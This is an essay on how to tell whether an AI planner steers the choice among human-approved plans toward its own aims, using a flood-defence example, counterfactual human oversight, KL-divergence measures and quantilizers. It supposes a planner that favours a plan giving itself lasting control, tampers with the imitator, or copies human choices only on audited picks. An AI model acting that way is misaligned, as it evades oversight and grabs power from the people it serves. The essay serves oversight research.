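# What a careful human would have picked, as the baseline for unsteered choice among plans

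## Why does choosing among approved plans need a baseline?

An AI planner takes a goal, such as adding a feature to a website or protecting a town from floods, and writes out the steps for reaching it. In many designs, and in some products already on sale, a person has to read and approve those steps before the work begins. This review limits what the planner can do, since a rejected plan goes no further. But a capable planner can write many plans for the same goal, and several may pass review. A person, a separate program, or the planner itself then has to pick one.

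Even when humans have approved every plan, the choice among them affects the outcome. A planner that acquired its own aims in training could advance them by favouring some approved plans over others. To claim that it has done so, we need a baseline, an account of which plan would otherwise have been chosen. One candidate is the choice a careful human would have made.

### Designs that separate planning from choosing

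Two published designs separate writing plans from choosing between them. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler would divide the work as a large organisation does, and he argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that plans in private and then acts. Generative models, which produce varied outputs from one request, write the proposals. Other models criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and budget. Most proposals are discarded, which Drexler regards as routine. He also warns that the work is divided by role and not by ability, so the same very capable model could fill any or all of the roles.

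That warning matters for choosing a plan because the first essay leaves some doubt about who chooses. It describes plans being selected "with the aid of" evaluation mechanisms, and one commenter took this to mean that an AI model could judge whether a plan meets people's preferences. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, more clearly assigns the choice to humans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

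The second design comes from David Dalrymple (davidad), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates three activities: modelling the world and recording what people want from it, planning against that model, and acting. The planning stage searches for policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A "bargaining solver" then calculates each policy's value to each group of stakeholders and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would benefit one group without making another worse off. The solver can use random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. The stakeholders then receive reports on the policy and vote on whether to deploy it. They therefore accept or refuse a policy that the solver has already selected, whereas people in Drexler's later essay compare plans.

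*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this routine in ordinary software work. An AI coding agent inspects a project's files and drafts a plan, the developer reads, edits or approves the plan, and the agent does the work. The study's 85 plan files came from public projects and ran from 116 to 5,227 words. One set out a staged move from one automated testing service to another, listing the files to change and the checks to complete before the old service could be removed.

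Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan mode" of this kind. The agent can explore the project and write a plan, but in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can accept and let the agent proceed without routine interruptions, accept and check each edit, or ask for more planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* documents a similar approval step for a rival agent.

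The user sees only one plan, so their answer doesn't compare it with another. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, advises them to ask what the plan could break, which step is riskiest, and which other options Claude decided against. The last question is sensible because the agent has already passed over the alternatives without submitting them for review.

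Software has also begun to compare results when several reach the user. In version 2.2 of its code editor, Cursor added a feature that waits for parallel agents to finish, evaluates each solution and recommends the best one, with reasons. The feature compares finished solutions rather than plans, and the user can ignore its recommendation. But a user who used to compare the results by hand now starts from that recommendation.

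### Eight ways to keep a city dry

Suppose a city asks a planner for flood defences, and the planner writes several dozen plans. A panel of engineers, lawyers and budget officers approves the eight that are affordable, legal, and able to hold back the worst flood the city expects in a century.

| Plan | Main work | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raise the existing river walls | Riverside streets lose their access to the water |
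| B | Build a movable barrier at the river mouth | Ships wait whenever the barrier closes |
| C | Widen and deepen the channel | The city centre becomes a building site for years |
| D | Restore wetlands upstream | Farmers outside the city give up land |
| E | Dig storage tunnels under the city | Most of the budget goes in the first two years |
| F | Clear the lowest-lying district | Several hundred households move |
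| G | Floodproof buildings one at a time | Thousands of owners have to cooperate |
| H | Install automatic gates and pumps | The planner's own software runs them from then on |

These eight plans are the approved set, meaning all the plans that have passed review for the task. The panel decides only whether a plan passes and doesn't rank the ones that do, so its review doesn't distinguish A from H. But the choice between them matters a great deal to the people of the city, because the burdens fall on different people and because H, unlike the other seven plans, gives the planner a lasting job.

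The panel could rank the eight plans, or tighten its requirements until only one passed. Either way, it would be making the choice itself, and it would need to understand the plans well enough to compare them, which takes much more understanding than checking each one against a list.

An online post, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, points out that when an overseer rates many of an agent's possible strategies as good, the agent may choose among them arbitrarily, and if some only look good, it may choose one of those. The city therefore faces two dangers. Plan E might rest on an error that the panel missed. Or all eight plans might be sound, and the planner might favour H because H suits the planner. In the second case, more checking would not find a fault in H, since H has none by the panel's standard.

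### Steering is a comparison

Suppose the planner picks H. A city council member complains that the planner has steered the city into handing over its floodgates. The company that operates the planner replies that H is the cheapest plan to run and that the city's own engineers would have chosen it too. The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about what would have happened if the planner's aims had played no part, and that can't be determined from the record of the pick.

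Steering is the difference a planner's own aims make to which plan it picks, compared with a baseline. The baseline is the choice that counts as unsteered, or the distribution of choices, since an unsteered process may not pick the same plan every time. Drug trials need a control group for much the same reason. The number of patients who recovered on the drug means little unless we know how many would have recovered without it.

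A planner can have an aim in this sense without hiding anything. Abubakar and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI coding tools favoured popular technologies even when these suited the task badly. A planner with that leaning would consistently tilt its picks towards popular technologies. How much steering this amounts to depends on the baseline. If human developers also favour popular technologies, as they may well do, the planner's picks would differ little from a baseline of human choices but a lot from one that gave every technology equal weight.

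At a minimum, therefore, a usable baseline must specify which of the approved plans an unsteered process would pick, and the planner must not be able to set the baseline. The two simplest candidates each have trouble meeting one of these requirements.

### Drawing lots

The obvious way to keep the planner's aims out of the choice is to pick a plan at random. Under a uniformly random baseline, each of the eight flood plans has a 1/8 chance of being picked. A planner that picked H far more often than that over many similar tasks would count as steering. If the draw used a public source of random numbers, like the one in davidad's design, the city could also prove that nobody had rigged it.

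The odds in a uniform draw depend on how many versions of each plan are listed. Suppose the planner submits ten versions of H, which differ in the make of the pumps and the order of construction, and all ten pass review. The approved set now holds seventeen plans, and a uniform draw produces some version of H with probability 10/17, or about 59%. Each entry is still equally likely to be drawn, but the planner has moved the baseline towards the plan it favours by writing more versions of it, so picking H most of the time no longer looks like steering.

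One could merge near-duplicates before the draw, but then someone has to decide which differences are too small to count. The make of a pump probably is too small, but who operates the gates surely matters, even though it may be a single line in a long document. A similar problem already comes up in practice. In *Multi Agent Planning (LLM Council)*, a post on Cursor's user forum, a developer reports running four agents on one task and getting four plans with only very subtle differences. It is unclear whether a lottery should treat those as four plans or as one.

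A uniform draw also does badly when flawed plans are common in the approved set, and there is some reason to expect them to be. A reply to *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* points out that good plans may be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step has a lot of freedom in all the others. If a faulty survey places the bedrock under the city four metres too high, a tunnel that would work at the true depth has perhaps one feasible route, while a tunnel that relies on the faulty figure can go almost anywhere. If the panel misses the error, the approved set might contain one sound tunnel plan and twenty unsound ones, and a uniform draw would pick an unsound plan twenty times as often as the sound one.

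The post proposes a subtler method than a plain lottery, rewarding the agent both for the score of its choices and for spreading them out. The agent's best strategy is then a particular distribution over plans rather than any single plan. That distribution resembles a reference distribution supplied by the designer, with extra weight on plans that score well. But a pass-or-fail review gives every approved plan the same score, so the extra weight cancels out and the reference distribution alone determines the choice among approved plans. The designer therefore still has to choose a baseline. A later comment in the same discussion similarly concedes that making one distribution the optimum helps only if someone has also ensured that the distribution is desirable.

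### Doing nothing

Safety researchers often compare what an AI system does with what would have happened had it done nothing. In davidad's design, stakeholders receive a report on the world's present course alongside one on the proposed policy. He has since called that draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA, but the comparison remains in the programme's current plans. In the May 2026 revision of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives the example of a safety requirement that caps the probability of some harm, measured against a world in which the system does nothing.

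That is a sensible way to measure harm. The city could use it to require that no plan make floods in the next town downstream more likely than they would be with no new defences. But a requirement like that is part of review, and all eight plans could meet it.

Doing nothing fails as a baseline for the pick because it is not one of the eight approved plans. The city asked for flood defences, and every plan differs from having none, so by this comparison an honest pick of A would count as a departure just as a self-serving pick of H would. Treating the plan that changes the least as the unsteered pick would introduce a preference for small changes, which is itself an aim, and one that nobody in the city has asked for.

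### Asking what a person would have picked

The human-choice baseline holds that the unsteered pick is the plan that a careful human would have picked from the approved set.

The choice a careful human would have made gives one of the approved plans, or a spread over them if careful people would differ. How likely each of the plans A to H would be is an empirical question. This baseline is also less affected than a lottery by padding the list with near-identical plans, because an engineer who reads ten versions of H that differ in the make of the pumps is unlikely to find H ten times as attractive.

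The main advantage of using the human's pick as the baseline is that it does not come from the planner's aims. The engineer will have leanings of her own: she may like concrete, distrust tunnels, or own a house in the district that plan F would clear. The planner did not give her those leanings, so it is not steering the choice when she follows them. This holds only to the extent that the planner has not influenced her view of the plans, a weakness that Drexler's competing models might reduce.

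People also have long experience with the results of human choices. Cities have built walls, channels and barriers for centuries, and they have had time to learn how such choices go wrong and to set up elections, audits and insurance in response. Nobody has comparable experience with plans that a machine picks for its own reasons, or with lotteries over machine-written plans. Experience with human choices is reassuring only to the extent that the new plans resemble the old ones, which is least certain for the most capable planners.

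The word "careful" excludes a lot of actual human behaviour. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The survey asked about single actions, such as running a command, so it does not show how people treat whole plans, but it suggests that a log of what busy people accepted would be a poor record of what careful people would have picked. The baseline is therefore a choice that, in most cases, nobody has made, and it depends on who the imagined chooser is and how much time and help that person gets.

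## What does "the plan a careful human would have picked" mean?

"The plan a careful human would have picked" needs a precise specification before anyone can predict that plan or compare a planner's choice with it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was working on this by 2016 under the name "counterfactual human oversight", and *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) records a $50,000 grant for the project. His idea was to base a system's behaviour on what a human operator would have done if involved, without involving one each time.

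### The human in the counterfactual loop

An automatic system usually runs alone, does what a human tells it, or acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano's Arbital post *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a fourth arrangement, in which the system rarely consults a human but always does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. For a planner with an approved set, the procedure would run as follows.

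1. The system flips a biased coin that lands heads with a very small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or once in 100,000 flips.
2. If the coin lands heads, the system sends the plans and the relevant context to a human and asks which plan to carry out. The answer can arrive long after the work has begun.
3. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, an imitator, meaning a model trained to predict or reproduce the human's pick, predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads.
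4. The system carries out the predicted pick.

The human's actual answer therefore checks the prediction and gives the imitator another example to learn from. It doesn't decide the current case, even when the coin lands heads.

A human can take hours over a decision that the machine makes in seconds, because the imitator predicts where her deliberation would end and the system acts on the prediction without waiting. Suppose a thousand machines each make 500 picks a day. At Christiano's rate, about five of those 500,000 picks would reach the human, who could spend more than an hour on each. If she had to review them all in an eight-hour day, she would have about a twentieth of a second for each. Christiano adds that if the imitator models people very well, the predicted human may be better than a real one in the loop, because the predicted human has had longer to think.

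The coin makes the prediction checkable. If nobody ever consulted the engineer, an imitator could give any answer about what she would have said, and no later event would contradict it. With a real coin, the imitator predicts what she will say if the coin lands heads, and sometimes it does and she answers. This works only if the imitator can't foresee how the coin will land. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a version in which the random selection comes after the system has made its decision. The human then reviews a random sample of all the cases, so a system that behaves well on those should behave well on the rest.

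However, random sampling provides little information about rare cases. A kind of plan that turns up once in 10,000 picks would reach the human about once in every billion picks. For such plans, the imitator would have to rely on whatever else it has learned about people. In Christiano's example, a person asks others to be careful with some boxes, and anyone who hears this can predict that she would object to dropping them. A later section discusses how far machines can make such predictions about whole plans.

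Christiano claims that, given a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that human oversight would have made too. When the prediction is right, the system does what the human would have told it to do, so consulting her would not have changed the result. Suppose the system picks plan H, the automatic gates and pumps, and H turns out badly. Either the prediction was wrong and the engineer would have picked something else, or she would have made the same mistake and picked H. If the claim is true, the system never picks H because H suits the system.

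That holds only if the system follows the procedure. Christiano says that every form of oversight needs the overseen system to "go along with it", and that the predictor adds another point where human involvement can fail. A planner that had its own aims and could tamper with the imitator, or ignore its output, would fail in the way the claim leaves out. The claim also doesn't cover how often either permitted kind of failure would happen. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) treats both as open problems. The system may cause harm by predicting the operator wrongly, and the operator may face matters too complex to reason about unaided.

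The loop is meant for systems that make more decisions than people have time to consider. A city that chooses flood defences once in a generation can ask its engineer directly. If a coin toss gave each decision a 0.001% chance of going to her, she would almost certainly never get the question.

### Highest rated and most likely to be picked

Christiano's related design relies on how highly the human would rate each option, instead of which option she would pick. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that an overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Christiano's sample question, Hugh rates an action on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a few hours to decide. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* draws the same contrast between imitating human decisions and making decisions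 that a human would evaluate favourably.

The two rules can recommend different plans when the system is unsure what the human would conclude. Suppose the engineer would spend part of her time testing the ground under the city. The system assigns a 60% chance that the test would find the ground sound, in which case she would pick plan E, the storage tunnels. Otherwise she would pick plan A, the higher river walls, which she considers fairly good either way.

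| Plan | Her rating if the ground is sound (60%) | Her rating if it is not (40%) | Expected rating | Chance that she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, tunnels | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 60% |
| A, walls | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 40% |

A system that copies her most likely pick digs the tunnels, with a 40% chance that the ground is bad, while an approval-directed system raises the walls.

The result also depends on how the human uses the scale. If she always gave 1 to the best plan and 0 to the others, each plan's expected rating would equal the chance that she would pick it, and the two rules would agree on E. In Christiano's example of the danger, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. With ratings of only 1 and 0, Arthur crosses because crossing is probably the right action,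 even though a mistake would be disastrous. Christiano suggests that Hugh should approve of crossing only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, and should punish a wrong crossing far more heavily than needless caution.

Some researchers still regard approval-direction as a kind of imitation, in which the agent imitates an unusual human who deliberates before every action. That seems right, though incomplete. A person who scored every plan using what the system knows and chose the highest-scoring one would pick A in the example above, and so would an accurate imitation of that person. The two rules therefore differ partly in which human the agent should imitate.

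Other participants in that discussion point out that an approval-directed agent can take actions the human would never have thought of, but it's less clear that an imitator can. This difference matters less when choosing among approved plans, because the planner has already thought of them and the human only has to pick one.

### What the designer has to fix

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* notes that a formal version of the design needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". For a choice among plans, those two phrases cover at least five settings.

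**The chooser.** The city could name its chief engineer, a panel, or the whole electorate, and Christiano mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop" as an extreme case. A group also needs a way to combine its members' views. Suppose three engineers each have a different favourite among plans A, B and D. Each rates her own favourite 1.0, the other two 0.3, and plan C, the wider channel, 0.8. Plan C then has the highest average rating, although none of them would pick it. Choosing one engineer at random and using her favourite would instead give A, B or D. In a system that learns from recorded answers, the chooser is in effect whoever enters those answers, and Christiano warns that someone other than the intended overseer might manage to enter them.

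More time lets the engineer catch more errors, but it also gives her more chance to change. Christiano worries that a person who thought about a question for a very long time might start to care less about the real world or become convinced she was living in a simulation. He thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be close enough to real life to avoid most of this, and easier to predict.

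**Information.** The careful human should, it seems, judge the plans by what the planner knows, because steering means the difference made by the planner's aims. *Abstract approval-direction* gives an example in which an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To judge the choice well enough, a person needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows, but she doesn't need to know where the diamond is. Now suppose a planner has simulated thousands of storms and found a tide at which the barrier in plan B fails. An engineer without the simulations would pick B, so the planner's honest pick of A would look like steering. If the engineer somehow knew which storms were coming, the planner could depart from her pick just because it knew less than she did.

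The engineer would probably need help to know what the planner knows. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a small share of the system's actions go to a second model, which can challenge an action, sending it to the human operator for a score. The operator can call on as many AI assistants as she needs, each working on the same principle. But if the assistants share the planner's aims, their advice could introduce those aims into the baseline.

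Arthur considers each action in turn, whereas a person picking a plan would normally compare them. An engineer who read only plan H might rate it highly for its low running costs. If she saw all eight plans together, she would be more likely to notice that only H leaves the planner's software in charge of the gates. The order and wording of the plans may also affect her choice, and the planner often controls both.

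### What "careful" adds

"Careful" could mean thorough or cautious, and thorough is the better reading. A thorough engineer might study all eight plans and pick B, the movable barrier, although the city has never had one. A cautious engineer might prefer A because the city already has walls. A baseline that required caution would favor familiar plans, and a similar preference for small changes is what made doing nothing a poor baseline.

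"Careful" has to describe a procedure. For example, the engineer reads every plan in full, has six hours, may question two colleagues, and writes down her reasons before she decides. The word can't simply mean that she makes no mistakes, because the city would then need another way to tell which pick was correct, and could use that without asking what a human would have done.

It helps if the city can carry out the procedure with real people, at least occasionally, because their answers provide something to learn from and check against. A system that learns from people's actual judgements can only use forms of reflection that people actually go through, a limitation Christiano accepts. He suggests having people interact with existing AI systems for about a week, but considers it an open question whether that would leave them well enough informed.

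A procedure of this kind also makes a test possible. Christiano proposes recording the context of a decision someone made quickly or under pressure, having people deliberate over it at length, and checking whether the machine's decision or the hurried human's is closer to their conclusion. If the machine's is closer, the machine is a better stand-in for a careful human than the hurried human is.

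### Equally careful people can pick different plans

Fixing the settings makes the question definite, but different settings would have given a different question and perhaps a different answer. Philosophers face a more ambitious form of this difficulty when they ask what is valuable for a person. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that it is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, such as a version with full information and unlimited time to reflect. He had found this view attractive but came to doubt that it could supply a single authoritative standard.

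One of his reasons is that the result may depend on the order of events. Two versions of a person might learn the same facts and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with different values. A thorough engineer who visits the farmers upstream before she looks at any flood maps may turn against the wetlands in plan D. If she is just as thorough but starts in the streets that flooded last time, she may want whatever can be built soonest, and find the farmers' complaints less pressing when she hears them.

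Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop idealising. If someone defined his values as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. The same question applies to the engineer's six hours, and a designer has to set a limit without a principle for choosing it.

The engineer may not be able to settle this by choosing how she wants to deliberate, because she may be torn about that as well. Asking what an idealised engineer would choose is circular, since the designer would first have to decide how to idealise her. An engineer who favoured D after her six hours would probably think the time well spent, but her satisfaction with the process doesn't prove much, since, as Carlsmith observes, brainwashing could also leave her satisfied.

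Carlsmith is writing about what is ultimately worth wanting, which is a much bigger question than which of eight flood plans to choose in a few hours. People's conclusions probably differ less after six hours of deliberation than after a thousand years. Even so, ordinary settings can change which plan a careful human picks, as these invented cases show.

| Imagined careful chooser | Conditions | Pick |
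|---|---|---|
| Budget officer | One afternoon, with a page on each plan | H, the cheapest to run |
| River engineer | One week, with the full surveys | B |
| Panel that includes riverside residents | One month, with public hearings | D, which leaves the riverfront open |

The person in each row could fairly call their work careful. A designer who wanted the city to end up with plan H could leave the planner unchanged and specify the budget officer as the careful human. The planner would then pick H, the baseline would also be H, and nobody would measure any steering.

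A city can see and argue about the designer's influence, unlike the planner's. The designer can publish the settings before the planner writes any plans, when it is harder to know which settings would favour which plan. The planner should have no part in choosing them. This conflicts with one attraction of approval-direction in Christiano's account, which is that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer. Such advice might improve the overseer, but it would also let the planner influence the baseline.

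The city can also try several sets of settings and see how much the picks vary. Carlsmith accepts that idealised versions of a person may disagree about a great deal and still agree on some things. Hardly any of them, he notes, would devote their resources to eating bricks. If a dozen reasonable versions of the careful human all picked A, B or D, the planner's pick of H would differ from every version's pick. If the versions split evenly between B and H, an accusation of steering would depend on which version the accuser preferred.

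### The human's pick as a rule and as a yardstick

The counterfactual loop uses the human's pick as a rule to follow, since the system carries out whatever plan the imitator predicts the human would have picked. The city could instead let the planner pick and use the human's pick as a yardstick, measuring how far the planner's pick departs from it.

Under the rule, the planner can still influence what goes into the approved set, but it doesn't make the pick. The city gives up any better judgement the planner has. If the planner understands the tides better than the engineer does, that understanding affects the pick only as far as she can follow it. Christiano says the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions is limited by the lower of the agent's and the overseer's abilities, and a rule of following the human's pick has a similar limit. He also admits that defining correct behaviour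 as what the user would have done seems intuitively safe but has no formal argument behind it.

If the engineer's choice is used as a yardstick, the city can benefit from the planner's knowledge, but it is harder to tell why the planner chose differently. When the planner picks A and the engineer would have picked B, the planner may have noticed something about the tides, or it may be pursuing an aim of its own. Giving the engineer the same information narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle which is right, because the planner may draw conclusions from that information that she can't.

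A wrong prediction by the imitator can put the wrong plan into action under the rule, while under the yardstick it produces a false charge of steering or hides real steering. But the yardstick doesn't strictly need an imitator. The city, or more plausibly a company whose planner makes thousands of picks, can choose some of them at random afterwards and give real people several days to consider each. This selection must be unpredictable too, because a planner that could predict which picks people would examine could choose as a human would in those cases and follow its own aims in the rest.

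The two uses also call for somewhat different choosers. For a rule, the designer wants the best judgement available and may accept a lot of help from AI assistants to get it. For a yardstick, the chooser's independence from the planner matters more, so an engineer who works with two human colleagues may be better than one who understands the plans more fully but learned about them from the planner. A company could combine the two uses. It could let the planner make most picks and check a random sample of them, but follow the human's pick whenever the approved set contains a plan that, like H, would give the planner a lasting role.

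## How is steering measured against human choice, and what does staying close guarantee?

If a city records only whether the planner and the engineer picked the same plan, it treats every disagreement alike, whether the planner took the engineer's second choice or a plan that almost no engineer would have picked. To tell these cases apart, the city needs the base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under the baseline. Suppose careful engineers, choosing under conditions the city fixed in advance, would pick the eight flood plans at these invented rates.

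| Plan | Chance that the human picks it | Score if the planner picks it |
|---|---|---|
| A, river walls | 0.30 | 1.74 bits |
| B, movable barrier | 0.20 | 2.32 bits |
| C, wider channel | 0.15 | 2.74 bits |
| D, wetlands | 0.12 | 3.06 bits |
| E, storage tunnels | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| F, clearing the low district | 0.08 | 3.64 bits |
| G, floodproofing buildings | 0.04 | 4.64 bits |
| H, automatic gates and pumps | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |

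### Steering in bits

The score is log₂(1/p), where p is the chance that the human would pick the plan. Each halving of p adds one bit, so a plan that engineers would pick half the time scores 1 bit, and one they would pick a quarter of the time scores 2. Plan H scores 6.64 bits because only one engineer in a hundred would pick it. A uniformly random baseline gives every plan a 1/8 chance, so H and A would both score 3 bits.

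One pick's score is hard to interpret alone, because an unsteered planner scores something too. A planner that drew its picks from the human rates would average 2.64 bits per pick, since it would sometimes pick unlikely plans, as engineers do. To judge a planner's policy over many such choices, one compares its whole distribution with the human one. The usual tool is KL divergence, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define in the standard way. If r is the planner's probability of picking a plan and p is the human's, then

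KL divergence = the sum, over all plans, of r × log₂(r/p).

A planner that copies the human rates has r equal to p for every plan and scores zero. One that always picks H scores 6.64 bits. One that always picks A still scores 1.74 bits, even though A is the engineers' favourite, because seven engineers in ten would have picked something else and this planner never does. Matching the human's favourite is therefore different from matching the human's spread. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

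The divergence depends on whether the planner or the human comes first in the formula. The version above puts the planner first, as do the KL penalties that developers use to keep a language model near its starting point during training. On this version, a planner that never picks F, but otherwise copies the human rates and shares F's 8% among the other plans in proportion, scores only 0.12 bits. With the human first, the divergence is infinite, because engineers sometimes pick F and the planner never does. The planner-first score rises sharply when a planner favours a plan that humans rarely pick, but barely rises when the planner avoids such a plan. A planner that was protecting one district for reasons of its own could therefore do so and still score low.

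### Where the probabilities come from

A predictor that predicted the engineer's choice well enough would give one plan, say B, a probability near 100%, which might leave no spread to measure. Picking either A or H would then count as an enormous departure, and the measure would show little beyond whether the planner agreed with her. A weaker predictor would give a wider spread, but partly because its predictions are worse. If it gives B a 20% chance, that could mean that one engineer in five would pick B, or that the predictor can't tell which plan they would pick.

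One reply is to vary things that should not matter. The city could predict what the engineer would pick if she saw the plans in another order, read different descriptions of them, sat in a slightly warmer room, or had just thought of a random word. Even if each prediction were certain, together they would form a spread. This is useful because people often pass over a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. Some changes do bear on the decision, though. Room temperature affects whether someone should put on a jacket, so warming the room slightly would spoil a prediction about that choice.

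This reply works better for a person who has to invent a plan than for one who has to choose from a list. The engineer has all eight plans in front of her, so she doesn't have to think of any herself. If she reads each one in full and takes six hours to choose, the order should matter little, and she may pick B however the list is shuffled. If shuffling does change her pick, the spread of her picks reflects how easily the order sways her, which is a poor guide to how reasonable each plan is.

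Disagreement among careful choosers looks like a better source. The city could name in advance the engineers, officials and panels it regards as equally legitimate, and record how often they pick each plan. That spread would reflect real differences of judgement, but it would also depend on whom the city included. Suppose only budget officers favour H. If they make up one chooser in a hundred, H gets 1%, and a planner that always picks H scores 6.64 bits. If they make up one in ten, H gets 10%, and the same planner scores 3.32 bits.

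Small probabilities are hard to estimate from records. If the true rate for H is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 100 human choices will contain no H. An analyst who then set its probability to zero would give any later pick of H an infinite score. An online post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests using a model trained on human behaviour and asking it how a good person would carry out the task. Such a model can assign probabilities to choices missing from the records. The post also notes that the model might imitate someone who only believes himself to be good.

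### How many picks reveal a tilt

KL divergence also measures how quickly evidence of a tilt builds up. Suppose an auditor suspects that a planner copies the human rates but picks H 4% of the time instead of 1%, with the other plans' rates scaled down slightly. After each pick, she divides the probability of that pick under her suspicion by its probability under the human rates, and she keeps a running product of the results. A pick of H multiplies the odds in favor of her suspicion by 4, while any other pick multiplies them by about 0.97.

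If her suspicion is right, she gains about 0.037 bits of evidence per pick on average. A formula from Kwa and colleagues, for a policy that copies a base distribution but sometimes substitutes one particular option, gives the same figure. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 6.64 bits, so she needs about 180 picks to reach them. In 180 picks, the tilted planner would pick H about seven times and an unsteered one about twice. A planner that always picked A would reach those odds in four picks, and one that always picked H in a single pick, provided that the auditor had named that suspicion beforehand.

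Instead of repeating the same eight plans 180 times, the auditor can sort plans by a feature, such as whether they give the planner a lasting role, and compare how often the planner and careful humans pick plans with that feature. An AI company could gather enough picks within a day. But she has to know the human rate quite accurately. If careful humans would pick such plans 2% of the time and the planner picks them 4% of the time, each pick yields about 0.011 bits of evidence, and she needs about 580 picks to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of steering. She also has to limit how many features she tests. An unsteered planner has up to a 1% chance of reaching those odds on any one feature, so an auditor who tests a hundred features should expect about one false alarm.

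A city that builds flood defences once in a generation will never collect this evidence. If the council thought there was a 5% chance that the planner had this tilt, a single pick of H would raise that to about 17%, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation. A planner could also follow the human rates in 999 small decisions and take the self-serving plan in the one that mattered. Its average score over all thousand would be less than 0.007 bits per decision.

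### A cap on every plan

Since detection can come too late, a designer may prefer to limit how far the planner can depart from human choice. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. A quantilizer samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the single best option. MIRI's *New paper* describes this as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximises a score.

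Suppose q is 0.25 and the planner ranks the flood plans in the reverse of the engineers' order, with H first and A last. The quantilizer then works as follows.

1. It goes down the planner's ranking and adds up the human probabilities until they reach 25%. H, G, F and E supply 1%, 4%, 8% and 10%, which makes 23%, and D supplies the last two points.
2. It divides each share by 0.25, so that the shares add up to 100%. H now has a 4% chance, G 16%, F 32%, E 40% and D 8%.
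3. It draws one plan at those odds.

With q = 0.25, the quantilizer can make a plan at most four times as likely as it was under human choice, because it keeps at most the plan's full human probability and then divides that by 0.25. In general, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

Taylor's bound on harm follows because expected harm is the sum, over the plans, of each plan's probability times the harm it does. If no plan does negative harm, multiplying every probability by at most 1/q multiplies the sum by at most 1/q. Suppose only H does harm, and it does 1,000 units. Engineers pick H 1% of the time, so human choice has an expected harm of 10 units. The quantilizer picks it 4% of the time, for an expected harm of 40 units, and a planner that always picks it does 1,000 units.

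The bound is useful because nobody has to know which plan is harmful. If human choice causes 10 units of harm on average, the quantilizer causes at most 40 on average, whichever plans are harmful and however perverse the planner's ranking is. Within that limit, the planner's aims still decide most of what gets built. Human choice would pick E, F or G 22% of the time, while the quantilizer picks one of them 88% of the time, and the chance of clearing the low-lying district rises from 8% to 32%.

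Taylor also showed that no other kind of rule can offer a better guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, an online post, explains why. If a rule makes some plan ten times as likely as the human would, all the harm might lie in that plan, and expected harm would then rise tenfold. A designer who wants to guarantee no more than a fourfold rise therefore has to cap every plan at four times its human probability. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible within that cap by giving the top-ranked plans as much probability as the cap allows.

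The same argument explains why the draw has to be random. A reader of another post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, asked why the machine shouldn't always take the option at the 95th percentile, which is good without being extreme. The problem is that this rule settles on one option. In the flood example, plan D is three-quarters of the way up the planner's ranking, and a planner that always picked it would make it more than eight times as likely as engineers do. *When to use quantilization* raises the same objection to rules that maximise a mixture of score and closeness to human behaviour, because they also tend to settle on a single action. When there are a very large number of possible actions, humans are very unlikely to pick any particular one, so a rule that always picks the same one could increase harm without limit.

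*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result about agents that learn from reward readings, some of which are false. An agent that always heads for the highest reading can do almost as badly as possible. A more sophisticated agent treats the readings only as evidence of the true reward. If it can't learn which ones are false, it can do just as badly, because it also ends up preferring one particular state.

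With eight plans and known probabilities, a quantilizer can be built with a random number generator. For open-ended tasks, commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggest sampling from a trusted model of human behaviour and keeping only the samples that score above a threshold, or, more simply, drawing n samples and taking the best. The second method gives a similar guarantee. If the planner draws four plans at the human rates and takes its favourite, it can choose H only if at least one draw is H, which happens 3.9% of the time.

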